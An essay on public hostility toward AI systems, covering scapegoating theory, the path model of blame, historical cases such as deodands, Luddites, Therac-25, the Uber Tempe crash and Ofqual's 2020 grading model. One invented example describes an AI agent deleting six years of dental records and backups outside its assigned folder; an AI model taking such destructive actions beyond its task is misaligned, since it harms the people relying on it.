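# Public hostility toward AI systems: scapegoating, backlash and the legitimacy of oversight

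## What counts as hostility, scapegoating and legitimate oversight

Public hostility toward AI systems is anger or contempt toward an AI system, its makers or the sites that house it, expressed through speech, boycotts, sabotage or violence. Some of it responds to real harm, but some is aimed at a machine because it is an easy target, and the people who could have prevented the harm may then face few consequences. Regulators, courts and companies have to make decisions about AI systems while people are still angry, and the public may not accept those decisions.

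In one invented case, Mr V falls for a fake kidnapping because he hears a cloned voice and does not check. Mrs V's TikTok videos made the cloning possible, a company deployed the AI system, and somebody used it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented this story and three similar ones to 199 Americans acting as mock jurors, each of whom judged two. Of these jurors, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself, which cannot stand trial or pay compensation.

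People confuse three questions in cases like this: whether the system caused the harm, who is answerable for it, and whether any resulting decision about the system deserves acceptance. Even if the system did cause the harm, the other two questions remain open. The parties who might be answerable usually include the developer, which builds and trains the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. Sometimes these are the same company.

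### Fear, opposition and hostility

Fear is the expectation of harm. A radiographer who worries that a new scan-reading system will miss tumours is afraid of it, and she may be right. If her union asks the hospital to drop the system and gives its reasons, that is opposition, and anyone can check the reasons. Hostility requires anger or contempt, as when colleagues wreck terminals or abuse the supplier's engineers. Fear often contributes to opposition and hostility, but plenty of people oppose a system without fearing it. A taxi driver can think driverless cars are perfectly safe and still want them off his streets. A backlash is a broad, organised reaction that works through politics, protest, boycott or the courts.

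Hostility to AI in general also differs from hostility to one named system. The psychologist Gordon Allport (1954), in *The Scapegoats*, a chapter of his book on prejudice, described prejudice as hostility toward a person simply because he belongs to a group. General hostility to AI has roughly that form, because any chatbot can be its target. Hostility to a named system involves an accusation that it did a particular thing at a particular time. Allport made a similar distinction among human scapegoats. Some religious and ethnic groups are blamed for almost everything, while "ad hoc" scapegoats, such as the American Medical Association in his day, are blamed for specific grievances for which they may be partly responsible. People can investigate an accusation against a named system and switch that system off, which they can't do with AI in general.

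Scapegoating a machine is only partly comparable to prejudice. Scapegoating a minority wrongs its members, whereas scapegoating a machine does mostly indirect damage: a culprit goes free, a fault stays unrepaired, or a victim gets no compensation.

### Why people scapegoat

The word "scapegoat" comes from the Book of Leviticus, where the high priest lays the sins of Israel on a live goat and sends it into the wilderness. Here, scapegoating means blaming a target more than its part in the harm justifies, in a way that relieves or benefits either those who blame or those who escape blame. As Allport stated, scapegoats may bear some of the guilt, but they receive more blame than reason can justify. The main theories mostly concern this relief or benefit, and they differ on what it is.

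The oldest modern explanation of scapegoating is that it relieves frustration. John Dollard, a psychologist at Yale, argued in the late 1930s that daily frustrations build up a "free-floating" aggression. People direct it at a target when society permits the attack and the target, usually a defenceless group, is easy to recognise. According to a reference article from EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, people displace their aggression when they cannot attack the real cause, as with a bad economy, or dare not, as with a dictator. If this is right, hostility to AI should rise with troubles that have little to do with AI, and people should direct it at whatever is visible and safe to attack. But Leonard Berkowitz showed that aggression has other sources and that frustration has other outcomes. Allport saw much truth in the theory but thought that explaining why one group becomes the target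 and its neighbour does not required history as well as psychology.

Peter Glick, a social psychologist writing in the 2000s, argued that a "viable" scapegoat has to look both able and malicious. In his ideological model, people in a crisis they cannot explain are drawn to an ideology that explains it by blaming a culprit and offers punishing or removing that culprit as the remedy. A weak group makes a poor culprit because nobody believes it could have done so much damage. The Nazis accordingly blamed a supposedly powerful world conspiracy, pointing to the success of Jews in banking and the press. In *The Psychology of Anti-Semitism*, Cuddy quotes Glick's conclusion that such ideologies have to exaggerate the competence of the group they accuse.

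Glick's model implies that an AI system becomes more likely to be scapegoated as its reputation for power grows, so developers who advertise that power would add to the risk. But AI systems also fit Dollard's conditions, because a chatbot is easy to recognise and cannot vote, sue or hit back. Few human groups have looked so powerful while being so defenceless, so it is hard to use AI cases to decide between the two theories.

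In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), Rothschild, Landau and colleagues studied scapegoating in the laboratory and proposed two separate motives for it. People who feel partly responsible for a harm blame someone else to relieve their guilt. People who face a harm with no clear cause find an enemy easier to live with than chaos, so they blame someone to regain a sense of control.

In the first experiment, 114 people on a university campus in the American Midwest filled in questionnaires. One group read that everyday habits destroy the environment and rated how much they shared those habits. Another read that the destruction came from "unknown sources" and rated how much control they had over events such as tornadoes and drought. The rest answered neutral questions about their personality. Everyone then rated how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment, on a scale from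 1 to 6. The average was 3.94 in the neutral group, 4.53 among those made to feel responsible and 4.66 among those told that the causes were unknown. Statistically, guilt accounted for part of the higher rating in the group made to feel responsible, and a lost sense of control accounted for part of it in the group told that the causes were unknown.

In the second experiment, 61 students read that climate change was the fault of their own generation, that it was the fault of middle-aged Americans, or that nobody knew the cause. Then they wrote a few sentences about either what made them a decent person or something in their lives that they fully controlled. Writing about decency reduced blame of international corporations only among students who had read that their generation was guilty, and writing about control reduced it only among those who had read that the cause was unknown. Students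 who had read that their generation was guilty blamed the corporations at 4.15 after writing about control and 2.90 after writing about their decency. For those who had read that the cause was unknown, the ratings were 2.92 after writing about control and 4.37 after writing about decency.

A third experiment, with 64 students, tested Glick's idea of viability by offering some students the oil companies to blame and others the Amish. Among students who had read that their own generation was at fault, those offered the oil companies felt less guilty than those offered the Amish (3.17 against 4.25). Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those offered the oil companies felt more in control of their lives (4.81 against 4.11) but, contrary to the model, also reported more guilt.

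These samples are small, with about ten people per condition in the second experiment, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The results are decent evidence that guilt and helplessness increase blame. But Rothschild and colleagues did not measure how much blame oil companies deserve, so the results cannot be used to judge whether 4.6 out of 6 is too much or 3.9 too little. The same limit applies to the five later studies in *A Cleansing Fire* (Rothschild and Keefer, 2017), in which personal guilt predicted outrage at corporations and expressing the outrage reduced the guilt. An accusation can be correct even if the motive for making it is self-serving. Rothschild also warned in an interview with PsyPost (2017) against using the work to discredit an opponent's anger, because the effect held for liberals and conservatives alike.

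René Girard, a French literary scholar, argued that scapegoating benefits the group rather than the individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Girard (1923—2015)*, his theory holds that people copy one another's desires, so they want the same things and become rivals. Rivalry spreads until it threatens the community. Then everyone turns violently on a single victim, uniting former enemies, and the victim's death or expulsion brings peace. The process works only if the participants don't see what they are doing and believe that the victim really was a monster.

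Girard claimed that all human culture grew from scapegoating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that nothing could count against this theory, since a violent myth confirms it and so does a peaceful one, because Girard would say the community had erased the violence. A more modest version can be tested. If a machine is a scapegoat in Girard's sense, people who agree on little else should unite against it and quarrel less with each other for a while. If they all denounce the machine but fight each other as much as before, it is not a scapegoat in that sense.

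### The path model of blame

All these accounts describe what somebody gains from blaming. To tell whether blame is excessive, we also need a way to judge how much blame the facts support. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) provides the most usable one. Its path model breaks the judgment into steps, and each step normally has to come out a certain way before the next one matters.

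1. Something happened that violated a norm.
2. An agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If there was no agent, people may feel angry, sad or worried, but they have nobody to blame.
3. The agent did it intentionally or unintentionally, and here the path forks.
4. If it was intentional, the agent's reasons count. Good reasons, such as self-defence, bring blame close to zero, and bad ones push it to the maximum.
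5. If it was unintentional, two things count: whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and whether the agent had the capacity to, which means both being able to foresee it and being able to stop it. Without both there is no blame.

Malle and colleagues also separate blame from anger. Anger can be about anything, even bad weather, and needs no justification, whereas blame needs what they call warrant. A person can call an act wrong without explaining why, but it is socially unacceptable to say that someone deserves blame without being able to give a reason. The expected reasons are the items on the path, which other people can check.

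The path model describes how people arrive at blame. Using it to judge how much blame is fair is a further, debatable step. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that people react to a harmful event at once, favourably or unfavourably, and then interpret the evidence in whatever way supports blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, holds that blame and judgments of cause may influence each other. If they are right, asking an angry public whether a system caused the harm is close to asking whether it dislikes the system. The model can still be used to judge whether blame is fair, but only if the facts come from a source other than the people doing the blaming, such as an accident investigation, logs or a court.

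AI complicates step 2. For Malle and colleagues, an agent is open to blame only if it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame infants. It is disputed whether any current AI system meets this condition, but experiments show that many people blame AI systems anyway. A system that doesn't meet it can still be a cause, and people can still be furious with it, but the blame has to fall on someone behind it.

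Blame is scapegoating when it exceeds what the target's causal role, intent, obligations and capacity support, and somebody gains from it. Blame within those limits is accountability, even when it is loud. Excessive blame from which nobody gains is a mistake rather than scapegoating, as when an engineer misreads a log, accuses the wrong program and withdraws the accusation once she sees the right log.

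Suppose a dental practice uses an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) to tidy its file server, and the agent deletes six years of patient records. The manager had let it delete any file, against the developer's written advice, and had cancelled the backup service to save money. She tells patients that the AI went rogue and switches it off in front of a local reporter. She is right that the agent deleted the records, but she was obliged to protect them and could have done so by keeping a backup or restricting the agent's permissions. She is scapegoating the agent by shifting blame to it when it deserves little or none. Her story lets her keep her job and gives her patients a culprit they can picture.

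Now change the facts. The practice followed its instructions and kept backups, and the agent wiped those as well. The developer had seen the agent delete files outside its assigned folder during testing, and released it without a fix or a warning. Patients boycott the product, and the developer's spokesman complains of a witch-hunt. He is wrong. His company meant no harm, but it had a duty to prevent this, foresaw it and could have held back the release. The patients may be every bit as angry as in the first story, and the blame is within its limits. (If they go on to threaten the developer's receptionist, that part is over the limit again.)

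Switching the agent off may be sensible in both stories, because a faulty machine is a hazard whoever is to blame. The people deciding whether to stop it need evidence about risk, but they do not need to establish who was at fault first.

### How fear spreads

Only a few people deal with the broken server. Everyone else hears about it, and what they hear depends on who passes it on. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed that risk behaves a little like a signal, and called their idea the social amplification of risk. News media, scientists, agencies, activist groups and friends relay the signal, and each can make a hazard seem larger or smaller than its direct harm would. The effects then spread, causing lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust of whole industries. The usual example is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the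 time but did lasting damage to nuclear power in the United States. The signal can also weaken, as with radon in houses, which causes lung cancer but prompts little public protest.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described one way this amplification happens in a 1999 article on "availability cascades". People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Each person who voices a worry makes examples easier to recall for the next, who has little independent information and takes the general worry as evidence. People who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or join in, because doubt makes them look callous. Activists and politicians who understand the process can start it on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a chemical dump under a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where in their view the alarm far exceeded the evidence of illness. A cascade can spread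 true beliefs as well as false ones, but it makes the number of worried people useless as evidence, because a million people may be relying on a handful of independent observations.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen, in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), focused more on the target. Over Easter 1964, some groups of young people scuffled and broke windows in Clacton, an English seaside town. National newspapers reported it as a day of terror. Police and magistrates got tougher, teenagers learned from the coverage to identify as mods or rockers, and larger crowds came to act out those roles at the next holidays. Cohen called this a moral panic and called its villains, the mods and rockers, folk devils. In his account, unlike the other two, the reaction helps produce more of the behaviour that people feared.

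"Panic" is a loaded word, however, and critics have attacked it for decades. P. A. J. Waddington argued in 1986 that scholars had called British alarm over mugging disproportionate without any standard for a proportionate reaction. Without such a standard, the label becomes a polite way to call people hysterical. It can also be badly wrong. In 1990 British ministers assured the public that beef was safe despite the cattle disease BSE, and in 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. Anyone who had diagnosed a panic in 1990 would have been dismissing justified alarm. All three theories therefore explain how a fear spread, but judging whether it was warranted requires evidence about the hazard itself. Nor do they settle how much weight regulators should give to public fear.

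### Two senses of legitimacy, and three sources of it

The dental manager who switches off her agent to general applause has what political scientists call sociological legitimacy, meaning that people accept her right to decide. The term also applies when people dislike the decision but go along with it. Normative legitimacy is the actual right to decide, judged by moral and political standards instead of popularity. An authority can easily have one without the other. A crowd that has found its scapegoat will accept whoever punishes the scapegoat, based on a false account of what happened. People may also ignore an authority that has every right to act and the facts on its side.

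Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote mainly about the European Union, distinguished two ways an authority earns acceptance. Input legitimacy comes from giving people a say, through elections, consultation or representation, and output legitimacy comes from results. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure between input and output is open, fair, competent and accountable.

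The European Central Bank's response to the euro crisis in 2012 had high output legitimacy but little input or throughput legitimacy. That summer its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and the bank then announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of governments in trouble. Borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell, and the bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme. It had almost no input legitimacy, because no electorate or parliament had voted on it. Throughput legitimacy was also low, because the bank's council deliberated in private and did not publish regular accounts of its monetary policy meetings until 2015. Opponents in Germany went to court to challenge the bank's right to run the programme, however well it worked.

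Schmidt thinks results, votes and procedure do not trade off evenly. Good results can make up for a missing vote to some extent, and a vote can make up for poor results. Good procedure makes up for neither and people barely notice it, but a secretive or biased procedure can undermine both. If an agency orders a dangerous AI system off the market and refuses to show its evidence, the decision may be right, but the developer's customers still have a fair reason to doubt it.

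## Machines broken and blamed before 2020

### The deodand

Until 1846, a coroner's jury in England could name an object or animal as the cause of an accidental death, and the owner had to give it up or pay the value the jury set. Lawyers called such an object or animal a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the Crown was supposed to spend the proceeds on charity. Horses were the most common deodands, but *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) also lists pots of scalding water and a hen that started a fatal house fire.

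Juries had a lot of freedom because they set the value of the object they blamed. When a mill killed a man in Buckinghamshire in 1377, the jurors charged three shillings for only the part that had been moving, and the miller kept his mill. When a boy had an epileptic seizure on a ship at Boston, in Lincolnshire, and fell onto rocks, the jurors blamed the rocks and valued them at fourpence. Butler sees mercy in such verdicts, but juries could also be harsh. After a drunken sailor fell to his death in 1336, the jury priced a single rope at ten shillings, more than a decent cow cost. Butler wonders whether the jury meant to punish the shipmaster for poor supervision.

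Some local lords and bishops had the right to collect deodands, which gave them a reason to declare objects deodands. In 1313 a merchant's servant drowned with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt. The bishop of Ely's officials declared the coins a deodand, and the bishop kept them until the merchant complained to the king. Butler calls the finding false. But a reader commented under her article that £50 in silver weighed about fifty pounds, enough to drown a man, so the officials may have been right about the cause even if they were greedy.

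In law, the deodand had nothing to do with fault. Lord Campbell, who introduced the bill to abolish it, explained this in the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 24 February 1845 vol 77 cc1027-34*). If a stranger took Campbell's sword without asking and killed somebody with it, Campbell would lose the sword. If there had been malice or gross negligence, the case was murder or manslaughter and the deodand did not apply. But in practice, juries imposed a deodand only when they thought the owner had been careless.

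Railway accidents gave juries many occasions to set deodands. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, quotes a law magazine on deodands that rose to £500, £800 and finally £2,000 in 1840. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslide at Sonning, in Berkshire. The company had put its third-class passengers close behind the engine, and the heavy goods at the back crushed their carriages. Nine people died. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and set a deodand of £1,000. A deodand was formally the price of the thing that had caused a death, but in practice the local jurors were fining the company for how it had arranged its train.

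Railway companies sent lawyers to the inquests and then challenged the fines in the Court of Queen's Bench, which by Campbell's account had quashed nearly all of them for ten years. The court reasoned that if the inquest record showed gross negligence, that amounted to manslaughter, so the jury should have accused a person and the deodand was void. Strong evidence against a company therefore made the fine easier to overturn. Thomas Wakley, the coroner for Middlesex and founder of *The Lancet*, had the Attorney-General check one £2,000 deodand against a railway that had kept on an employee with a record of serious offences, but the court still quashed it.

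Butler credits the abolition mainly to railway interests, and the companies did lobby for it. But Wakley, who was not sympathetic to them, also thought the law did no good, and Campbell said he would not abolish it unless families gained a right to sue. The Attorney-General objected that the payment depended on the value of the object and not on the harm (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 August 1846 vol 88 cc624-7*), and this objection is hard to answer. A cheap horse that killed a father of six would cost its owner far less than a locomotive that killed a bachelor. The money also went to the Crown or the local lord, although officials sometimes passed it on. In 1837 a stuntman named Robert Cocking died when his parachute failed, and the Treasury granted the parachute to a fund for his widow.

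The MP James Stuart Wortley made the best argument for keeping deodands, telling the Commons that they were the only cheap and quick compensation the poor could get. His motion for an inquiry lost by 51 votes to 6. In August 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave families a right to claim damages. Wortley was at least partly right, because families now had to prove negligence and financial loss in an expensive court, and Kirton-Darling reports that judges awarded compensation "rarely and begrudgingly". In May 1853 The Spectator was still complaining that the law could not reach "the truly responsible persons".

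The deodand put a price on a "guilty" wheel, but the owner paid it, so the law could work without anyone believing that the wheel was guilty. It took the wrong amount and usually gave the money to the wrong people. Still, it was better than some of what came later at making sure that blame for a machine extended beyond the machine itself.

### The Luddites

In 1811 stocking-knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking into workshops and smashing knitting frames in the name of Ned Ludd, a fictional leader. The attacks spread to Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire and recurred until 1816. "Luddite" has since become a word for anyone who dislikes new technology.

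The knitters had more specific complaints. War with France had cut off export markets, bread was expensive, and some employers were lowering pay rates and hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship to make cheap, shoddy stockings. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, an Act of 1799 had forbidden trade unions and collective bargaining. The knitters' demands included minimum wages and a ban on flooding the trade with untrained workers.

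Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called breaking machines to put pressure on employers "collective bargaining by riot" and pointed out that workers had been doing it for generations. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. In 1765 they smashed machines again and won the right to choose their employers when the yearly contract ended. The machines did not threaten their jobs, since nobody could mine deep coal without them.

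For knitters, breaking frames had practical advantages over striking. They worked in small groups scattered over many villages, usually on frames rented from the employer, and they had no strike fund. If they stopped work, somebody hungrier could take over their frames, unless the frames were broken. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that destroying frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce the firms that owned them.

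Evidence from the East Midlands strongly suggests that the Luddites did not hate machines as such. The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old, and the knitters made their living from it. They often broke the frames of employers who underpaid and left other employers' frames alone. Hobsbawm gives similar examples from other trades and periods. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 but fought the later typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them.

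In Yorkshire, by contrast, the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames because the frames did their work. They were hostile to the machine itself, but only to that one machine in their own trade, and events proved them right about the threat. Hobsbawm set out to defend the early labour movement against its detractors, so he may have been too ready to find strategy in riots. But Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, which reviews decades of later research, reaches much the same view. It adds that farm labourers in many places had lived with threshing machines for decades before they smashed them in 1830, and that the big waves of machine-breaking came in years of economic slump.

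The frustration theory of scapegoating could explain some of the machine-breaking, because knitting frames had not caused the closed export markets or the ruined harvest behind the slumps. But most of the Luddites' targets belonged to people who could have met their demands. Breaking forty of a Nottinghamshire hosier's frames put more pressure on him, whereas blaming a scapegoat would have taken pressure off him.

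The government answered mainly with force. It deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight in the Peninsula in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron opposed the measure in his first speech in the Lords, in which he described the knitters' hunger. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for murdering William Horsfall, a mill owner. The knitters had also tried lawful means, but the Lords rejected a bill to regulate their trade after it passed the Commons in 1812.

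The troops and hangings helped to end the attacks, but they did not persuade people that the state was in the right. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. During the threshing-machine riots of 1830, even some magistrates advised farmers to give up their machines. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, rebuked them and told them that machines were entitled to the same legal protection as any other property.

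### The computer as scapegoat

Knitters who broke frames in 1811 knew whose they were, but computers made it harder to know whom to blame and also gave people a new excuse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Her examples were the bank clerk who blames the computer for an error and the student who blames it for a late paper. The excuse is often true but incomplete. People who have found one explanation stop looking for others, and then nobody has to answer for the harm.

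Her main case was the Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. In one accident, in Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for an electron beam. The software could not keep up with an edit that fast and left the machine in a lethal mixture of the two settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator pressed a key to carry on, as operators had learned to do because they saw error messages so often.

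A software bug killed these patients, but blaming only the bug leaves out two decisions by the manufacturer and the poor testing that let the bug through. The same kind of bug in the previous model, the Therac-20, did little more than blow fuses, because separate hardware locks stopped the beam. The manufacturer removed those locks from the Therac-25 and relied on the software. It also told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

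Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability. So many people contribute to a system that no single person seems to have caused the harm, which she called "many hands". Programmers treat bugs as a natural hazard. Companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied her earlier argument to machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples. They repeat her comparison with a shooting. The bullet plays a part in the death, but nobody would blame the bullet, because it has no intentions. People are more tempted to blame an AI system, partly because its makers describe it as intelligent and autonomous.

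Machine learning also adds an excuse that ordinary software did not offer. Suppose engineers build a system that finds tumours, show that it is 94% accurate, and confirm the figure in hospitals. It will misread about 600 out of 10,000 scans. When one of those 600 patients complains, the engineers can reply that the system is performing as promised. Cooper and colleagues argue that this treats the error rate as a fact of nature, although people decided that 94% was good enough. If the rate turns out worse than promised, the engineers can call the difference a bug. They can also blame chance, since changing the order of the training examples can change which tumours a system misses.

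The engineers have a point. No test for cancer is perfect, and radiologists miss tumours too. A hospital that rejected every system with a known error rate could harm more patients than it protected. If the 94% figure was reported honestly, was better than the alternative and was known to the doctors, a single misreading may be nobody's fault. But the guarantee covers only how often the system fails. Somebody must still be accountable for the choice of threshold, for errors that are concentrated in one group of patients, and for what happens to a patient after a wrong result.

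Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for many such harms, so that whoever is best placed to prevent them pays even without proof of fault. This resembles the deodand but fixes its two worst faults, because the payment would depend on the injury and go to the victim. They warn that companies can also blame the human user, and cite Tesla's treatment of accidents involving its Autopilot driving system as an example.

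### Attacks on robots

By then people had begun to attack machines that looked and moved a little like living things. The most famous example was hitchBOT, a Canadian robot with a bucket for a body and foam arms. It could chat but not walk, so it depended on strangers to carry it from place to place. It crossed Canada in 2014 and later toured Germany without serious trouble. In the summer of 2015 it set out across the United States, and after two weeks somebody in Philadelphia tore off its arms and head. The police never identified the attacker, so any motive is a guess. One act of vandalism, after a year in which strangers had helped the robot travel, is poor evidence that the public hated robots.

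Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) let a wheeled humanoid robot move around a shopping centre in Osaka. Children repeatedly blocked its path, even when it asked them to move, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. The researchers found that the risk of abuse was highest when several children surrounded the robot with no parent nearby. They then programmed the robot to estimate that risk and move toward taller people, who were usually adults. In a trial in the same shopping centre, this reduced the abuse.

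In a companion study, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues spent 13 days interviewing children who had just physically mistreated the robot. Twenty-three children, aged five to nine, gave usable answers. Most said the robot seemed more like a person than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive what they were doing to it. Their main reasons for mistreating it were that they wanted to see how it would react or that they enjoyed it.

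The answers of 23 small children are weak evidence about adult politics, but they are a good reason not to treat every damaged robot as a sign of protest. The children mostly described curiosity and fun, not anger or contempt. The robot's human-like appearance didn't protect it, and the prospect of a reaction was part of the attraction.

Other attacks, like the Nottinghamshire knitters' frame-breaking, were plainly about what the owner was doing with the machine. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco used a security robot to patrol the pavements around its building, where homeless people had been camping. People who felt the robot was harassing them put a tarpaulin over it, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The charity withdrew it.

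The attacks in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, were more serious. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, began testing there in 2017, usually with an employee behind the wheel. *The New York Times* reported at the end of 2018 that people had attacked its vans at least two dozen times in two years. They threw rocks, slashed a tyre and tried to force vans off the road. One man stood in his driveway and pointed a revolver at the employee in a passing van.

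Some of the reasons were specific. One couple who confronted the vans said that one had nearly hit their ten-year-old son, and the husband objected to having his streets used for an experiment. Nobody had asked residents whether they wanted the tests. The couple's opposition was reasoned, though running a van off the road is an indefensible way to express it. The man with the revolver told police that he despised the cars and mentioned a woman killed by a driverless car in neighboring Tempe. That car belonged to Uber, so he was blaming Waymo's vans for what another company's car had done, which comes close to prejudice in Allport's sense.

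### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car as the safety driver, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over if something went wrong.

Within a day or so, after watching the dark video from the car, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault because any driver would have struggled to avoid the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, contradicted her after a full investigation, whose findings it published in November 2019.

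The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching between labels. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's developers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

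The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because false alarms had been making the cars brake violently. By then even full braking could not have prevented the crash, and in that situation the design allowed only a gentle slowdown and a warning sound. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided her in 17.

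Vasquez had been streaming a television talent show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later said she had been listening to the show, not watching it.

Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Aviation psychologists had studied this problem, which they called "automation complacency", for decades, but Uber had no adequate way of dealing with it.

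The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona, which had courted driverless-car companies and barely supervised them, and noted that Herzberg had been crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The consequences were much more one-sided than the findings. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a prosecutor announced that she saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but no executive or engineer was charged. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised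 probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from older disasters such as the accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame went to control-room operators whose instruments had misled them about a stuck valve.

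The term fits Vasquez's treatment better than her conduct. She could brake and steer, and her main duty was to watch the road, but she looked at her phone for a third of the trip. Under the path model, she deserved some blame because she had an obligation to prevent the crash and at least some capacity to do so. But Uber also had an obligation, and it had more capacity. Months before the crash, it could have kept the second employee in the car, left Volvo's automatic braking on or programmed its software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

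## How governments blamed algorithms for exam grades and benefit decisions, 2020–2021

Rafaela Vasquez took the blame for a crash that Uber had been better placed to prevent. By contrast, in August 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, shifted blame from people to a machine. He told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their exam grades, although the algorithm had done roughly what his government asked for.

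In March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, closed England's schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled the summer exams. These included A levels, which students take at about 18 and which decide most university places. Williamson directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to produce grades anyway and keep them in line with earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got and a ranking of the students in each subject.

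Ofqual had a decent reason not to award the teachers' grades without adjustment. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out.

### How the model set a grade

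The model was ordinary arithmetic. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the formula for the share of a school's students who should reach a certain grade or better in a subject:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years. The rest of the formula adjusts for the ability of this year's class, judged by its results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. Ofqual worked out what share of students with similar GCSE results normally reach the grade nationally (*q*), and did the same for the school's earlier classes (*p*). It multiplied the difference by *r*, the share of students whose GCSE results it could trace, so the adjustment was smaller when records were missing.

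In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past students had got a B or better. The 2020 class had stronger GCSEs (43.7% against 38.3%) and *r* was 0.89, so the prediction rose to 47.5%. That came to 17 students in a class of 35, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got a B or better. Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries slightly nationwide to meet a national target for each subject.

An invented state school has 20 students in A-level history. Over the past three years, 10% of its history students got an A and none got an A*. This year's students have much the same GCSE results as earlier ones, so there is no adjustment and the school is allowed two As, which is 10% of 20. Their teacher submitted five. The top two students in the ranking keep their As, while the third, Priya, drops to a B along with the fourth and fifth. Priya may be as good as last year's A students, but the model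 uses only her place in the ranking, not the A her teacher submitted. If the class's GCSE results had been good enough to raise the predicted share of As by five percentage points, the school would have been allowed three As and Priya would have kept hers.

An exceptional student at a weak school had a worse problem. In the subject Ofqual used as its example, 36.1% of students with the best GCSEs got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in a middle band. Replacing one middle-band student in a class of 20 with one who had the best GCSEs therefore raised the predicted share of A*s by only 1.8 percentage points, or about a third of one A*. At a school that had never had an A*, that rounded down to none. Ofqual knew about this, estimated that it affected about 0.2% of grades, and expected appeals to correct them.

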